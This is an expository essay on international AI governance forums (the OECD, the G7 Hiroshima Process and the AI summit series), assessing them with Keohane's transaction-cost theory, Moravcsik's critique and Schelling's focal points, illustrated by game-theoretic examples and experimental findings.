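# Transaction costs and focal points in international AI forums

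## The forums and the question asked of them

Since 2019 governments have built up several international forums for discussing rules on artificial intelligence, and three stand out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the earliest intergovernmental text on AI and has staff working on the subject. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies plus the European Union, runs the Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2023 a changing group of governments has also met at a series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England. "Forum" here means any recurring setting in which governments, sometimes with companies, discuss AI rules, whether or not it has a legal charter.

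None of the three forums has produced a binding rule on AI, but institutionalist political scientists would say they may still be useful. In their view, states build international institutions largely to make it easier to reach and check agreements and to predict what others will accept. AI forums are a fairly clean test of this idea because they cannot compel anyone, so any effect they have must come about in some other way.

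### The OECD's AI instruments

The oldest text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019, a year after an OECD committee agreed to convene an expert group. It begins with a short set of definitions, followed by five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI systems and five recommendations for national policy. The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that the term includes generative AI. In May 2024 it updated the principles, adding for instance that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways.

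An OECD recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, but governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to put it into practice. Non-members may adhere too. Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles* reported 47 adherents, including the EU, at the time of the 2024 revision. Unlike the United States, China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

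Between ministerial meetings, the work continues in the Digital Policy Committee, a standing committee of government delegates that has had a working party just for AI since 2022. The committee must report to the OECD's governing council on how governments are carrying out the Recommendation, and the first of these reports led to the 2024 revision. The OECD also runs an AI Policy Observatory, opened in February 2020, whose website includes a live database of national AI strategies and policies that governments can update and compare.

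Fifteen countries founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 as a separate body to support the ethical adoption of AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) judged in *Global AI governance* that its members had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance initiatives. In July 2024 it combined with the OECD in what the OECD (2024) called an "integrated partnership" of 44 countries. According to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The members include the United States but not China. The entry conditions are more demanding than those of most AI forums. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the 2019 Recommendation, show that it takes an active part in promoting responsible AI, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year.

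### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's leaders launched their process at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to work out how governments might jointly handle generative AI. By the end of October they had two documents. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is a "living document" meant to build on the OECD principles. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns the principles into "voluntary guidance" for the companies and laboratories that build the most capable models, with eleven actions in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. In December 2023, according to *AI Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the G7 combined the code and a set of principles for all AI actors into a single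 policy framework.

The G7 includes the United States but not China. Since May 2024, however, countries outside the G7 have been able to join a Friends Group by endorsing the "spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process. In October 2025, the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed 57 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates but not China. A parallel community for companies and other organisations included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), though only 34 of them took part in that meeting. Joining requires very little of a government, and the group's action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary actions.

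The G7 has no permanent staff, and its presidency passes to a different country each January, so the Hiroshima Process relies on other bodies for support. Japan's communications ministry hosts the Friends Group meetings, and the OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the one in 2026. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to follow up on the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened the resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the code. Leaders have paid the process less steady attention than officials have. An update to the questionnaire came out in May 2026, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

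### The summit series

The AI summits have the highest profile of the three forums and the least formal structure, with no charter or fixed membership. The host government chooses whom to invite and tries to get as many guests as possible to endorse a text.

The Bletchley Park summit focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The governments that endorsed it set an agenda of identifying shared risks and building "respective" national policies, and agreed to meet again in 2024.

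At the Seoul summit, a small group of leaders signed a declaration with an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety, and a larger group of ministers signed a separate statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both. The ministers' statement was closer to a work programme. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

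The Paris summit shifted the discussion to access to AI, sustainability, jobs and energy use, which take up most of its statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The statement commends the earlier summits' work on safety in a short paragraph and does not mention thresholds. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

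India organised the New Delhi summit's agenda around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science and energy efficiency. In the summit's declaration, published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments mostly "take note" of new platforms and guidelines, nearly all labelled voluntary. The United States and China both endorsed it. The declaration initially had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more brought the total to 91 within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

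| Summit | Host | Main text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Yes, both | No, neither |
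| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France and India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

The two leading AI powers have signed the same text at two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi. The first text contained few obligations and the second hardly any. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and governments also changed between summits (the Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, the Trump administration at New Delhi). Still, a long list of signatures is weak evidence that governments agreed on much.

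The host does the work between summits, and no shared staff will continue it from one host to the next. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes how the working group they co-chaired met for seven months before the Paris summit with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. For the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, the Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. Swiss federal departments are preparing the event, and a notice carried by Berufsbildung Schweiz estimates the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host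 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

### Institutions, regimes and soft law

Political scientists use the word "institution" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it means an organisation. For Robert Keohane, the American scholar most closely associated with institutionalist theory, an institution is a persistent and connected set of rules, formal or informal, that assigns roles, limits what states do and shapes what they expect of one another. The OECD is both an institution in this sense and an organisation. The summit series is not an organisation, and whether it is an institution depends on whether anything in it persists apart from the habit of meeting.

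A regime is narrower because it belongs to one area of policy, such as trade or nuclear non-proliferation. Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition, still the standard one, covers the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which governments' expectations converge in that area. Because this definition includes convergence, anyone who speaks of "the AI regime" has already assumed part of what needs to be shown.

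Scholars of AI governance tend to speak more carefully of a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes the AI landscape in these terms. Roberts and colleagues call it a weak complex. They acknowledge some links, such as the Hiroshima Process's use of OECD and GPAI work, but find that the bodies mostly work in isolation. They also count bodies outside the three families described above, including the United Nations, its cultural agency UNESCO and the Council of Europe.

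Nearly everything these forums have written is soft law. In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the term a usable definition based on three features of an international commitment: how strongly it obliges states, how precisely it defines what they must do, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Hard law rates high on all three, and soft law falls short on at least one. The Bletchley Declaration falls short on all three. The OECD Recommendation is also weak on obligation, but it has a permanent committee review implementation.

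Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise than a treaty, and governments will often sign it when they would refuse anything more binding. But they may do little to carry it out afterwards. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues note that fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency on the policy tools it proposed, and the rest faced no consequences.

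### What institutions are supposed to do

Institutionalists claim that institutions make it easier for states to reach agreements and to check that others are keeping them. They also claim that institutions help governments' expectations converge, so that each can tell which of several workable arrangements the others are likely to choose.

Keohane developed the first half, which concerns transaction costs, the costs of finding partners and of negotiating, drafting, monitoring and revising an agreement. These do not include the cost of doing what the agreement requires. The second half rests on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that parties expect each other to choose because it stands out.

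There are good reasons to doubt that either mechanism will help much with AI. Roberts and colleagues accept that states, with no common government above them, cannot be sure what their rivals intend or whether anyone will enforce an agreement, and that institutions help by providing a framework and a channel for communication. But they raise two difficulties. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, which makes them wary of restraint however easy it is to discuss. International institutions have also multiplied so much that their mandates overlap and they interfere with one another. If so, another forum could make cooperation harder.

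The theory raises three questions about the AI forums. Do governments spend less on negotiating, drafting and monitoring AI agreements than they would without the forums? Has any of the forums' texts become the one that governments and companies expect each other to use? Can a forum without permanent staff lower these costs or produce such a text?

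## What transaction costs between states are

Building an AI forum takes negotiation, and governments could instead settle each AI question as it came up, in whatever meeting suited them. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why states in general would agree on a framework for making agreements when they could simply make the agreements. Both that paper and his fuller answer in *After Hegemony* (1984) start from an economist's argument about pollution.

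### The Coase theorem turned round

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who harm one another can, under certain conditions, bargain their way to an efficient outcome without an authority directing them. Keohane imagines a paint factory whose soot lands on the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000 by enclosing its yard and drying indoors, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The soot stops whether or not the law makes polluters pay, and the law only determines who pays to stop it. If polluters must pay, the factory spends the $10,000 itself. If the factory is allowed to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to stop, which leaves both better off.

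If the Coase theorem applied directly to world politics, institutions would be unnecessary. Governments would already have made every worthwhile deal, and any remaining conflict would come from incompatible interests. But the theorem depends on three conditions: a legal framework that fixes who is liable for harm, perfect information, and zero bargaining costs, including the costs of organising the parties and paying compensation. Keohane inverted the theorem, reasoning that if institutions are worthless when all three conditions hold, they can be useful only when at least one fails. He observed that all three fail all the time in relations between states.

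International regimes do little about the lack of law, since sovereign states can overturn whatever liabilities they accept. Keohane expected more from them on information and bargaining. A regime often comes with organisations that give governments a place to meet and a secretariat, permanent staff who can broker a deal and supply all members with the same information. Agreed principles save negotiators from arguing the basics afresh each time. A regime also puts related issues in front of the same people, who can then trade a concession on one for help on another. Such trades are hard to arrange when different ministries handle the two issues, because one ministry always loses. (By the same logic, splitting related issues between regimes makes trades across them harder.)

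Keohane also claimed that regimes lower the transaction costs of legitimate bargains and raise those of illegitimate ones. His example was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade regime that preceded the World Trade Organization. Its rules forbade most discriminatory trade deals and justified retaliation against governments that made them. A government considering import quotas on nuts and bolts had to think about how they would affect its next attempt to open foreign markets to its semiconductors. AI forums can do little to raise the transaction costs of illegitimate bargains in this way. If a government ignores the OECD Recommendation or a summit declaration, others gain no right to retaliate, although they may trust it less next time. The case for the forums therefore rests almost entirely on lowering the transaction costs of legitimate bargains.

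How much a regime reduces transaction costs depends on what Keohane called issue density, the number and importance of the issues that arise within a policy area. Where issues are few and largely unrelated, separate agreements work well enough. Where they are many and entangled, each new agreement may interfere with the others, and checking it against one set of rules is easier than checking it against every earlier deal. A navy that wants passage through a strait may find that its rights depend on wider decisions about territorial waters. AI policy looks fairly dense. Rules on testing models, reporting incidents and sharing information all have to define which systems they cover, and a company caught between two definitions would have to satisfy both. But Keohane admitted that density is difficult to measure, because nobody can say exactly where a policy area ends. Density can also make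 regimes harder to build. Keohane cited the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, where the many links between issues raised the transaction costs of reaching any agreement.

Transaction costs can also be too low. With three or more parties there may be no stable deal, because some member of any coalition could do better in another, and if switching is effortless they can renegotiate forever. Keohane took this criticism of Coase seriously, and wrote of regimes "arranging" the costs of bargaining rather than simply minimising them. Having many AI forums could cause similar trouble if a government that disliked the outcome in one could easily reopen it in another.

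### Five costs, and two other obstacles

Keohane listed information separately from transaction costs, though he allowed that it could be counted as one. Counting everything together is simpler, and the total can be divided into the costs of search, negotiation, drafting, monitoring and revision. Negotiation includes arranging compensation for a reluctant party.

Doubts about monitoring can prevent states from reaching an agreement. Keohane compared governments to people in the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer less than a good one is worth, so owners of good cars don't sell, and some sales that would have suited both sides never happen. A government that makes its decisions in secret is like the owner of a good car. It may intend to keep its word, but its partners cannot tell, so they value its promise less.

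Transaction costs do not include the cost of complying with an agreement. A government that agrees to have advanced models tested before release must pay for the testers, no matter how quickly diplomats negotiated the agreement.

Some governments would refuse an agreement even if reaching it took no time or money. Keohane used the word "discord" for situations in which governments see each other's policies as obstacles and do not try to adjust their policies. He noted that a government may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may turn down a deal that benefits it because the deal would benefit others more. A lead in AI is an obvious candidate for such a good. If the parties would not sign even if bargaining were free and instant, the obstacle is unwillingness rather than transaction costs.

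### When a forum pays for itself

Keohane expected regimes to develop only where making agreements ad hoc costs more than setting up a regime and making them inside it. Suppose, for example, that a forum costs 40 units to build, and that each agreement costs its parties 10 units to reach ad hoc but 4 inside the forum.

If each agreement is worth 12 to the parties jointly, they will make it with or without the forum, since 12 is more than the transaction cost of 10 they would face without it. The forum saves them 6 per agreement. Six agreements save 36, slightly less than the cost of the forum itself, and a seventh brings the savings to 42, which is enough to cover it. From then on, the governments have made the same agreements at a lower total cost.

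If each agreement is worth only 8, nobody will spend 10 to reach one outside the forum. Inside the forum, each agreement nets 8 − 4 = 4, so the forum breaks even at the tenth agreement. It takes longer to recover its cost than in the first case, but it achieves more, because none of the ten agreements would exist without it.

Both cases follow from one formula. Let *F* be the cost of building the forum. For each agreement, let *a* be its cost when reached ad hoc, *r* its cost inside the forum and *v* its joint value. If *v* is greater than *r*, the forum adds min(*a*, *v*) − *r* per agreement and covers its cost after *F* / (min(*a*, *v*) − *r*) agreements, rounded up. An agreement worth less than *r* is not worth making, either ad hoc or inside the forum.

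The return is lower for whoever pays the set-up cost. Keohane pointed out that an organiser, usually a government, must expect to gain more than it puts in, while others may benefit without contributing. If four governments share the saving of 6 equally and one has paid the whole 40, that government gains 1.5 from each agreement and recovers its outlay only at the twenty-seventh. A host may still think this worthwhile if it wants something else from the event, such as prestige or investment.

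It also matters whether the 40 is a one-off. Keohane argued that regimes are easier to keep than to create, because members can go on using what they have already built. The OECD can do this because it had committees and staff long before it took up AI. A summit with a new host each time has less to reuse. If governments had to rebuild a forum for 40 every year, they would need to make seven of the more valuable agreements a year to justify it.

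So far every party has gained. Suppose instead that an agreement is worth 15 to one government but leaves another worse off by 3. The joint value is still 12, but the losing government will refuse unless the winner compensates it. If compensation is impossible, cutting the cost of talks from 10 to 4, or even to nothing, makes no difference. A forum with a wide agenda might make compensation possible if the winner has something to offer in another policy area. But a government that fears for its security may refuse any offer.

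### The argument for AI forums

In these terms, the case for AI forums has three premises:

1. Some AI agreements would benefit every government whose participation they need.
2. Governments fail to make some of these agreements because reaching them costs too much.
3. The AI forums cut that cost.

If all three are true, and the cut is large enough, the forums bring about agreements that governments would not otherwise make.

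Keohane's theory cannot show that worthwhile agreements exist. He took it as given that governments want agreements, for reasons including domestic politics and ideology, and asked only when they would also want a regime. In AI, governments plausibly want common definitions and compatible reporting forms, because differences burden their own companies. It is much less certain that they want limits on what the most capable models may do, since, as Roberts and colleagues argue, they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage.

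An agreement's success depends less on how many countries sign it than on whether the few governments that would have to give something up also see a benefit. Keohane warned that the countries keenest on cooperation are often those that expect to gain more than they contribute, and that a joint effort can fail if the strong states stay out. A country with no advanced AI developers gives up nothing by endorsing restraint on them.

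The premise that forums reduce transaction costs needs evidence from the negotiations themselves. The fact that governments keep holding meetings does not show that the meetings save them anything. Keohane cautioned against this kind of reasoning, because an institution may perform a useful function and yet have arisen for some other reason, and a different arrangement might have worked as well or better. Frequent talks also do not show that agreement has become easier to reach. Keohane quoted the political economist Susan Strange on the trade diplomacy of the 1970s, when officials exchanged "soft words" and endless drafts while their governments went ahead with "hard deeds".

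The claim that high transaction costs prevent good agreements is the most contested of the three. If it is false, the forums may still save governments some effort, as in the case where each agreement was worth 12, but they would not bring about any new agreements.

### Do governments need help to bargain?

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik doubted that transaction costs between states are high. His 1999 article *A New Statecraft?* examined five negotiations that shaped the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Many scholars had credited the Community's own officials with making these talks succeed. Officials who specialised in gathering information and working out compromises would be valuable if governments found these tasks costly. But national governments have millions of employees and long experience of diplomacy, so Moravcsik asked why they would need a handful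 of international officials to supply them with ideas.

He chose major treaty-level bargains because Community officials had no vote or other formal power in them, so any influence had to come through information and persuasion. For each bargain, he asked whether officials had launched proposals, mediated compromises or mobilised supporters, and whether governments were already doing these things themselves. Most earlier studies had skipped the second question. He also drew testable predictions from five rival explanations of officials' influence: political skill, impartiality, legitimacy as champions of Europe, technical expertise, and the ability to connect groups inside the member countries.

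He found that the officials contributed little in four of the five negotiations, and sometimes got in the way. Before the Treaty of Rome of 1957, Jean Monnet, the well-known advocate of European unity, promoted an atomic energy organisation and secretly urged national leaders to drop the common market. German and Dutch politicians had made the main proposals for that market, and it went ahead. In the farm policy talks of the 1960s, the European Commission, the Community's executive, wanted low support prices and openness to imports, but governments chose high prices and protection.

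The longer working paper version of *A New Statecraft?* (1998) gives more detail on the two monetary cases. The leaders of France and West Germany launched the European Monetary System of 1979 in secret, through personal representatives and outside the Community's formal channels. In the talks that produced the Maastricht Treaty in 1991, the government holding the rotating presidency did most of the mediating, helped by fewer than a dozen officials in the secretariat of the Council of Ministers, where the governments meet. Even Luxembourg, the smallest member, mediated well.

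The exception was the Single European Act of the mid-1980s, which cleared the way for a single market. Commission officials and members of the European Parliament combined technical proposals into a package that no single national ministry had both the knowledge and the motive to assemble. They also helped organise the multinational companies that stood to gain. Moravcsik still judged their influence secondary, because they made the agreement broader and quicker without changing who gained most from it. The obstacles they removed lay more within countries, among ministries and business groups, than between governments.

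Moravcsik concluded that European governments usually bargain efficiently without help, because the transaction costs of finding and negotiating a deal are small compared with what they stand to gain. In the worked example, this would mean that most agreements governments want are worth far more than 10. He presented this in the working paper as a finding about international negotiation in general, but in the published article he wrote more cautiously that nobody should assume the costs to be uniformly high.

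Moravcsik saw reasons for and against generalising this finding, and they bear on how far it applies to AI. Community officials were unusually powerful, so if they rarely mattered, officials in weaker organisations should matter even less. But the Community was also a stable group of a dozen or so advanced democracies, with capable civil services and forty years' practice in dealing with each other. He accepted that its established rules and habits may have reduced uncertainty in the talks. This concession is important because it allows that bargaining was easy partly because an institution had already made it easy, as Keohane would expect.

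Another weakness of the sample is that all five negotiations ended in agreement, so it excludes any deal that governments never reached because the effort was too great. Moravcsik also looked only at costs that arise before an agreement, leaving out monitoring and enforcement. He suspected that these later costs are often higher, since governments have reasons to reveal what they want while bargaining but to hide their cheating afterward.

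If he is broadly right, the AI forums should differ in how much they reduce transaction costs. The G7 governments resemble the ones he studied and could probably have negotiated a code of conduct without much help. The 91 countries and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration are much more varied, and the smaller governments among them have more to gain when somebody else does the preparatory work.

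Oran Young, a leading theorist of international regimes, criticised the study, and Moravcsik replied in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999). Young argued that governments seeking the best terms for themselves make threats and promises and commit themselves to positions, until the talks become rigid and need a skilled leader to free them. He also pointed to negotiations that dragged on for years, such as the GATT rounds and the nuclear arms talks, and to others that failed, such as those on climate change. He took these as signs that bargaining between states is costly.

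Moravcsik answered that he had tested for this kind of rigidity. If governments needed an honest broker, they would have misjudged each other's preferences, failed to suggest compromises, trusted Community officials more than one another, and relied on those officials most where they disagreed most over shares. He found none of this. He added that a government with a reason to hide its true position from its rivals has the same reason to hide it from a mediator.

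He thought talks were often slow because governments were waiting for something at home. The timing of Maastricht suited the electoral calculations of the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Nuclear arms talks moved slowly until Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims, and then finished almost at once. These examples are not a controlled test, but they show that a slow negotiation need not have high transaction costs. Nor does a quick one need to have low transaction costs, since governments may have agreed beforehand or the text may require little of them.

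The two ended up closer than they first appeared. Moravcsik granted that good bargains may be harder to find with more parties, less capable governments or looser rules. He claimed only that transaction costs between states vary and are very low in some areas. The premise about failed agreements therefore has to be tested against AI's own record. Supporting it would take an example of an AI agreement that the necessary governments wanted, that would have benefited them all, and that fell through because of the effort of reaching it.

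### Signs of lower costs

Such a case would be hard to find, because governments may leave no record of an agreement they thought too costly to attempt. Even when an agreement succeeds, its costs are hard to total because they are spread across salaries, travel budgets and ministers' time. Working out how much a forum saved would also require knowing what the same agreement would have cost without it, which nobody can observe. Governments that get on well are also more likely to set up forums together, so easy agreement inside a forum may be due more to its members than to its procedures.

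Researchers have to rely on indirect signs of the five costs. Each cost has at least one, and each sign has an alternative explanation that researchers need to rule out.

| Cost | Sign that a forum has lowered it | What else could produce the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Governments with no earlier channel on AI meet at the forum and later make an agreement | They would have met elsewhere |
| Negotiation | The same governments settle comparable texts in less time or fewer rounds | The later text asks less of them, or they already agreed |
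| Drafting | Negotiators reuse the forum's definitions or clauses | The wording is too vague for anyone to object to |
| Monitoring | Governments rely on the forum's reports in place of their own enquiries | Nobody is checking very hard |
| Revision | Members change one part of a text without reopening the rest | The change is minor |

Continued membership is further, but weak, evidence that a forum lowers transaction costs. Keohane compared states to customers who can always decline to buy, so a government that keeps paying for a forum presumably benefits from it. But the benefit could be prestige, and the Global Partnership on AI's annual fee of €20,000 is so small that paying it is little evidence of any benefit. Regular contact between working-level officials is better evidence, because Keohane thought it gave governments high-quality information about what their partners were likely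 to do. The number of meetings, signatures or pages measures how active a forum is, not whether it has lowered transaction costs.

All these signs are more convincing alongside a comparison. The best comparison would be between negotiations inside and outside a forum, with the same governments discussing similar subjects and terms that at least one of them found uncomfortable. If no such comparison exists, drafts or negotiators' accounts might show that negotiators skipped some work because the forum had already done it.

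## What a focal point is, and when it helps

Even without transaction costs, governments could have several texts they would all accept and no obvious way to choose between them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by settling on a focal point, meaning whatever they expect to stand out to everyone else too. The idea applies only where there are several stable outcomes, which game theorists call equilibria. An outcome is stable if nobody can gain by moving away from it alone.

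### From Grand Central Station to a river

Schelling asked his students how they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not agree on a time or place beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. The station's only advantage over many other meeting places is that the other person is likely to think of it too. The choice depends on "each person's expectation of what the other expects him to be expected to do", a phrase quoted in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020).

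The two strangers in New York only want to meet, but in another of Schelling's examples the two sides' interests partly conflict. Two army commanders cannot talk, and each would like to stop advancing without fighting a battle. A river between them is an obvious place to stop, although it may leave one army with less territory or poorer land. Schelling thought the disadvantaged commander would accept the river anyway, because each side expects the other to stop there and a battle would be worse than giving up the land.

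A focal point is easy to confuse with a norm. A norm is a rule that people think they ought to follow, and some will follow it even when others don't. A focal point carries no such obligation, so a government using a text only as a focal point would drop it as soon as it expected the others to.

A precedent, or earlier decision, can make an outcome stand out, but parties may ignore it. For example, the Paris statement does not include the risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul.

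Equal shares often stand out, but a focal point can be unequal, as the river example shows. A compromise, which gives each side part of what it wants, can also fail to bring the sides to agreement. In an experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992), which Isoni and colleagues review, two players who pooled four aces could share £10 if their demands added up to no more than that. When one player held three of the aces, the obvious divisions were £5 each or £7.50 and £2.50. Of the players with three aces, 24 per cent demanded £6, a round number between £5 and £7.50. But 48 per cent of the players with one ace demanded £5, and any pair who made those two demands got nothing.

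A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Parties need common knowledge of whatever makes an outcome stand out. Summits are a good way to create this common knowledge because governments endorse a text in front of each other. But two rival texts can both be common knowledge while nobody knows which one the others will use.

### Two reporting templates

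Suppose two states must each choose a template for AI companies' reports on their safety practices. Companies that operate in both countries save work if the templates match. The first state prefers template A and the second prefers template B, perhaps because each resembles one already in use at home. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff.

| | Second state chooses A | Second state chooses B |
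|---|---|---|
| First state chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First state chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Matching on either template is stable. If the states have no cue and cannot talk, the usual benchmark is the mixed equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the templates. Let *q* be the probability that the second state chooses A. The first state is indifferent when 3*q* = 2(1 − *q*), so *q* is 0.4. By the same reasoning, the first state chooses A with probability 0.6. They match on A with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and on B with the same probability, so they match 48 per cent of the time. Each state's expected payoff is (0.24 × 3) + (0.24 × 2) = 1.2.

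Now suppose template A stands out, say because a well-known forum has published it, and each state expects the other to choose it. Both then choose A every time. The second state would have preferred B, but it gets 2 instead of 1.2. The less favoured state does better this way however unequal the payoffs are. If matching gives the favoured state *L* and the other state *S*, the mixed equilibrium gives each state *LS*/(*L* + *S*), which is always less than *S*.

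The cue works only if each state is confident enough that the other will follow it. The second state should choose A only if it thinks the probability that the first will too is above *L*/(*L* + *S*), which is 60 per cent here. If the payoffs were 10 and 1, it would need to be about 91 per cent sure. The more a template favours one side, the more confident the other must be to accept it.

### When cheating pays

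A cue changes what governments expect of each other, but sometimes no expectation is enough to make them cooperate. Suppose two states promise not to build a dangerous kind of model. If both keep the promise, each gets 3. If one cheats alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would be better off if both kept the promise than if both cheated.

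Suppose a summit declaration makes restraint the most prominent option, and each state is certain the other will comply. Each would still get 4 by cheating and only 3 by complying. If it instead expected the other to cheat, it would get 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better in both cases, so neither state has a reason to keep its word, however well known the declaration is.

The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) built a theory of regimes on this difference in *Coordination and collaboration*. In some situations, states want to avoid the same bad outcome, such as mismatched templates. In others, such as a prisoner's dilemma, they miss an outcome they would all prefer because they decide separately. States can solve the first problem by coordinating, and a convention is enough because a state that departs from it immediately suffers from the mismatch, without anyone having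 to punish it. The second problem calls for collaboration, which requires ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance, so Stein expected it to need more formal institutions.

Repetition blurs the line between collaboration and coordination problems. If the two states face the same choice every year, each can threaten to stop complying for good once the other cheats. A cheater then gains 1 in the year it cheats and loses 2 in every later year, so a state has no reason to cheat if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. But a repeated game has many other stable arrangements, with stricter or looser limits and different divisions of the burden. As Martin and Simmons (1998) put it in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, repetition turns collaboration problems into coordination problems. A prominent text could then help states choose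 among the arrangements, though only if they can detect cheating. Stein doubted that states would often sustain cooperation this way, because a state can disappear and so cannot treat the game as endless, and because the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation leads it to defect.

Restraint on AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If a state that built the dangerous model alone would also endanger itself, the payoff from cheating alone might be 2 instead of 4. With the other payoffs unchanged, each state would keep the promise if it thought the other at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and a public commitment could help by raising each state's confidence that the other will keep its promise. So people may disagree about whether a declaration on dangerous AI can do any good because they have different views of how much a government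 would gain from breaking it. If governments mainly want AI to give them an advantage over their rivals, the prisoner's dilemma is the better model.

### Focal points in the laboratory

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested Schelling's idea in 1994 by asking two groups the same questions. Participants in one group gave any answer they liked, while those in the other tried to give the same answer as a partner. Geurts (2015) presents the results.

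| Request | Most common free answer | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Name any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% |
| Write down any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% |
| Write down any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% |
| Write down any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% |

On the question about years, two randomly chosen people would match on one of the leading answers about 39 per cent of the time if they were trying to match, and about 2 per cent of the time if they weren't. The answers for colours and numbers also show that a focal point need not be the option people like best. More people chose blue than red when they could choose freely, but red gave a better chance of matching. Similarly, the AI text that governments like best may not be the one they expect each other to use.

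These participants did not care which answer they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, tested what happens when players do care. Pairs chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if both chose the same one. When every match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, enough for two random players to match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then made each option pay one player $5 and the other more, with X and Y favouring different players. When the difference was 10 cents, the expected matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would achieve. When the favoured player received $6 or $10, the rates were 46 and 47 per cent.

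When the payoffs differed by only 10 cents, players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, perhaps because they expected their partners to hold out for Y. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs from a tenth to three times the usual size, and found that higher stakes improved matching on the prominent label only when the players had no conflict of interest.

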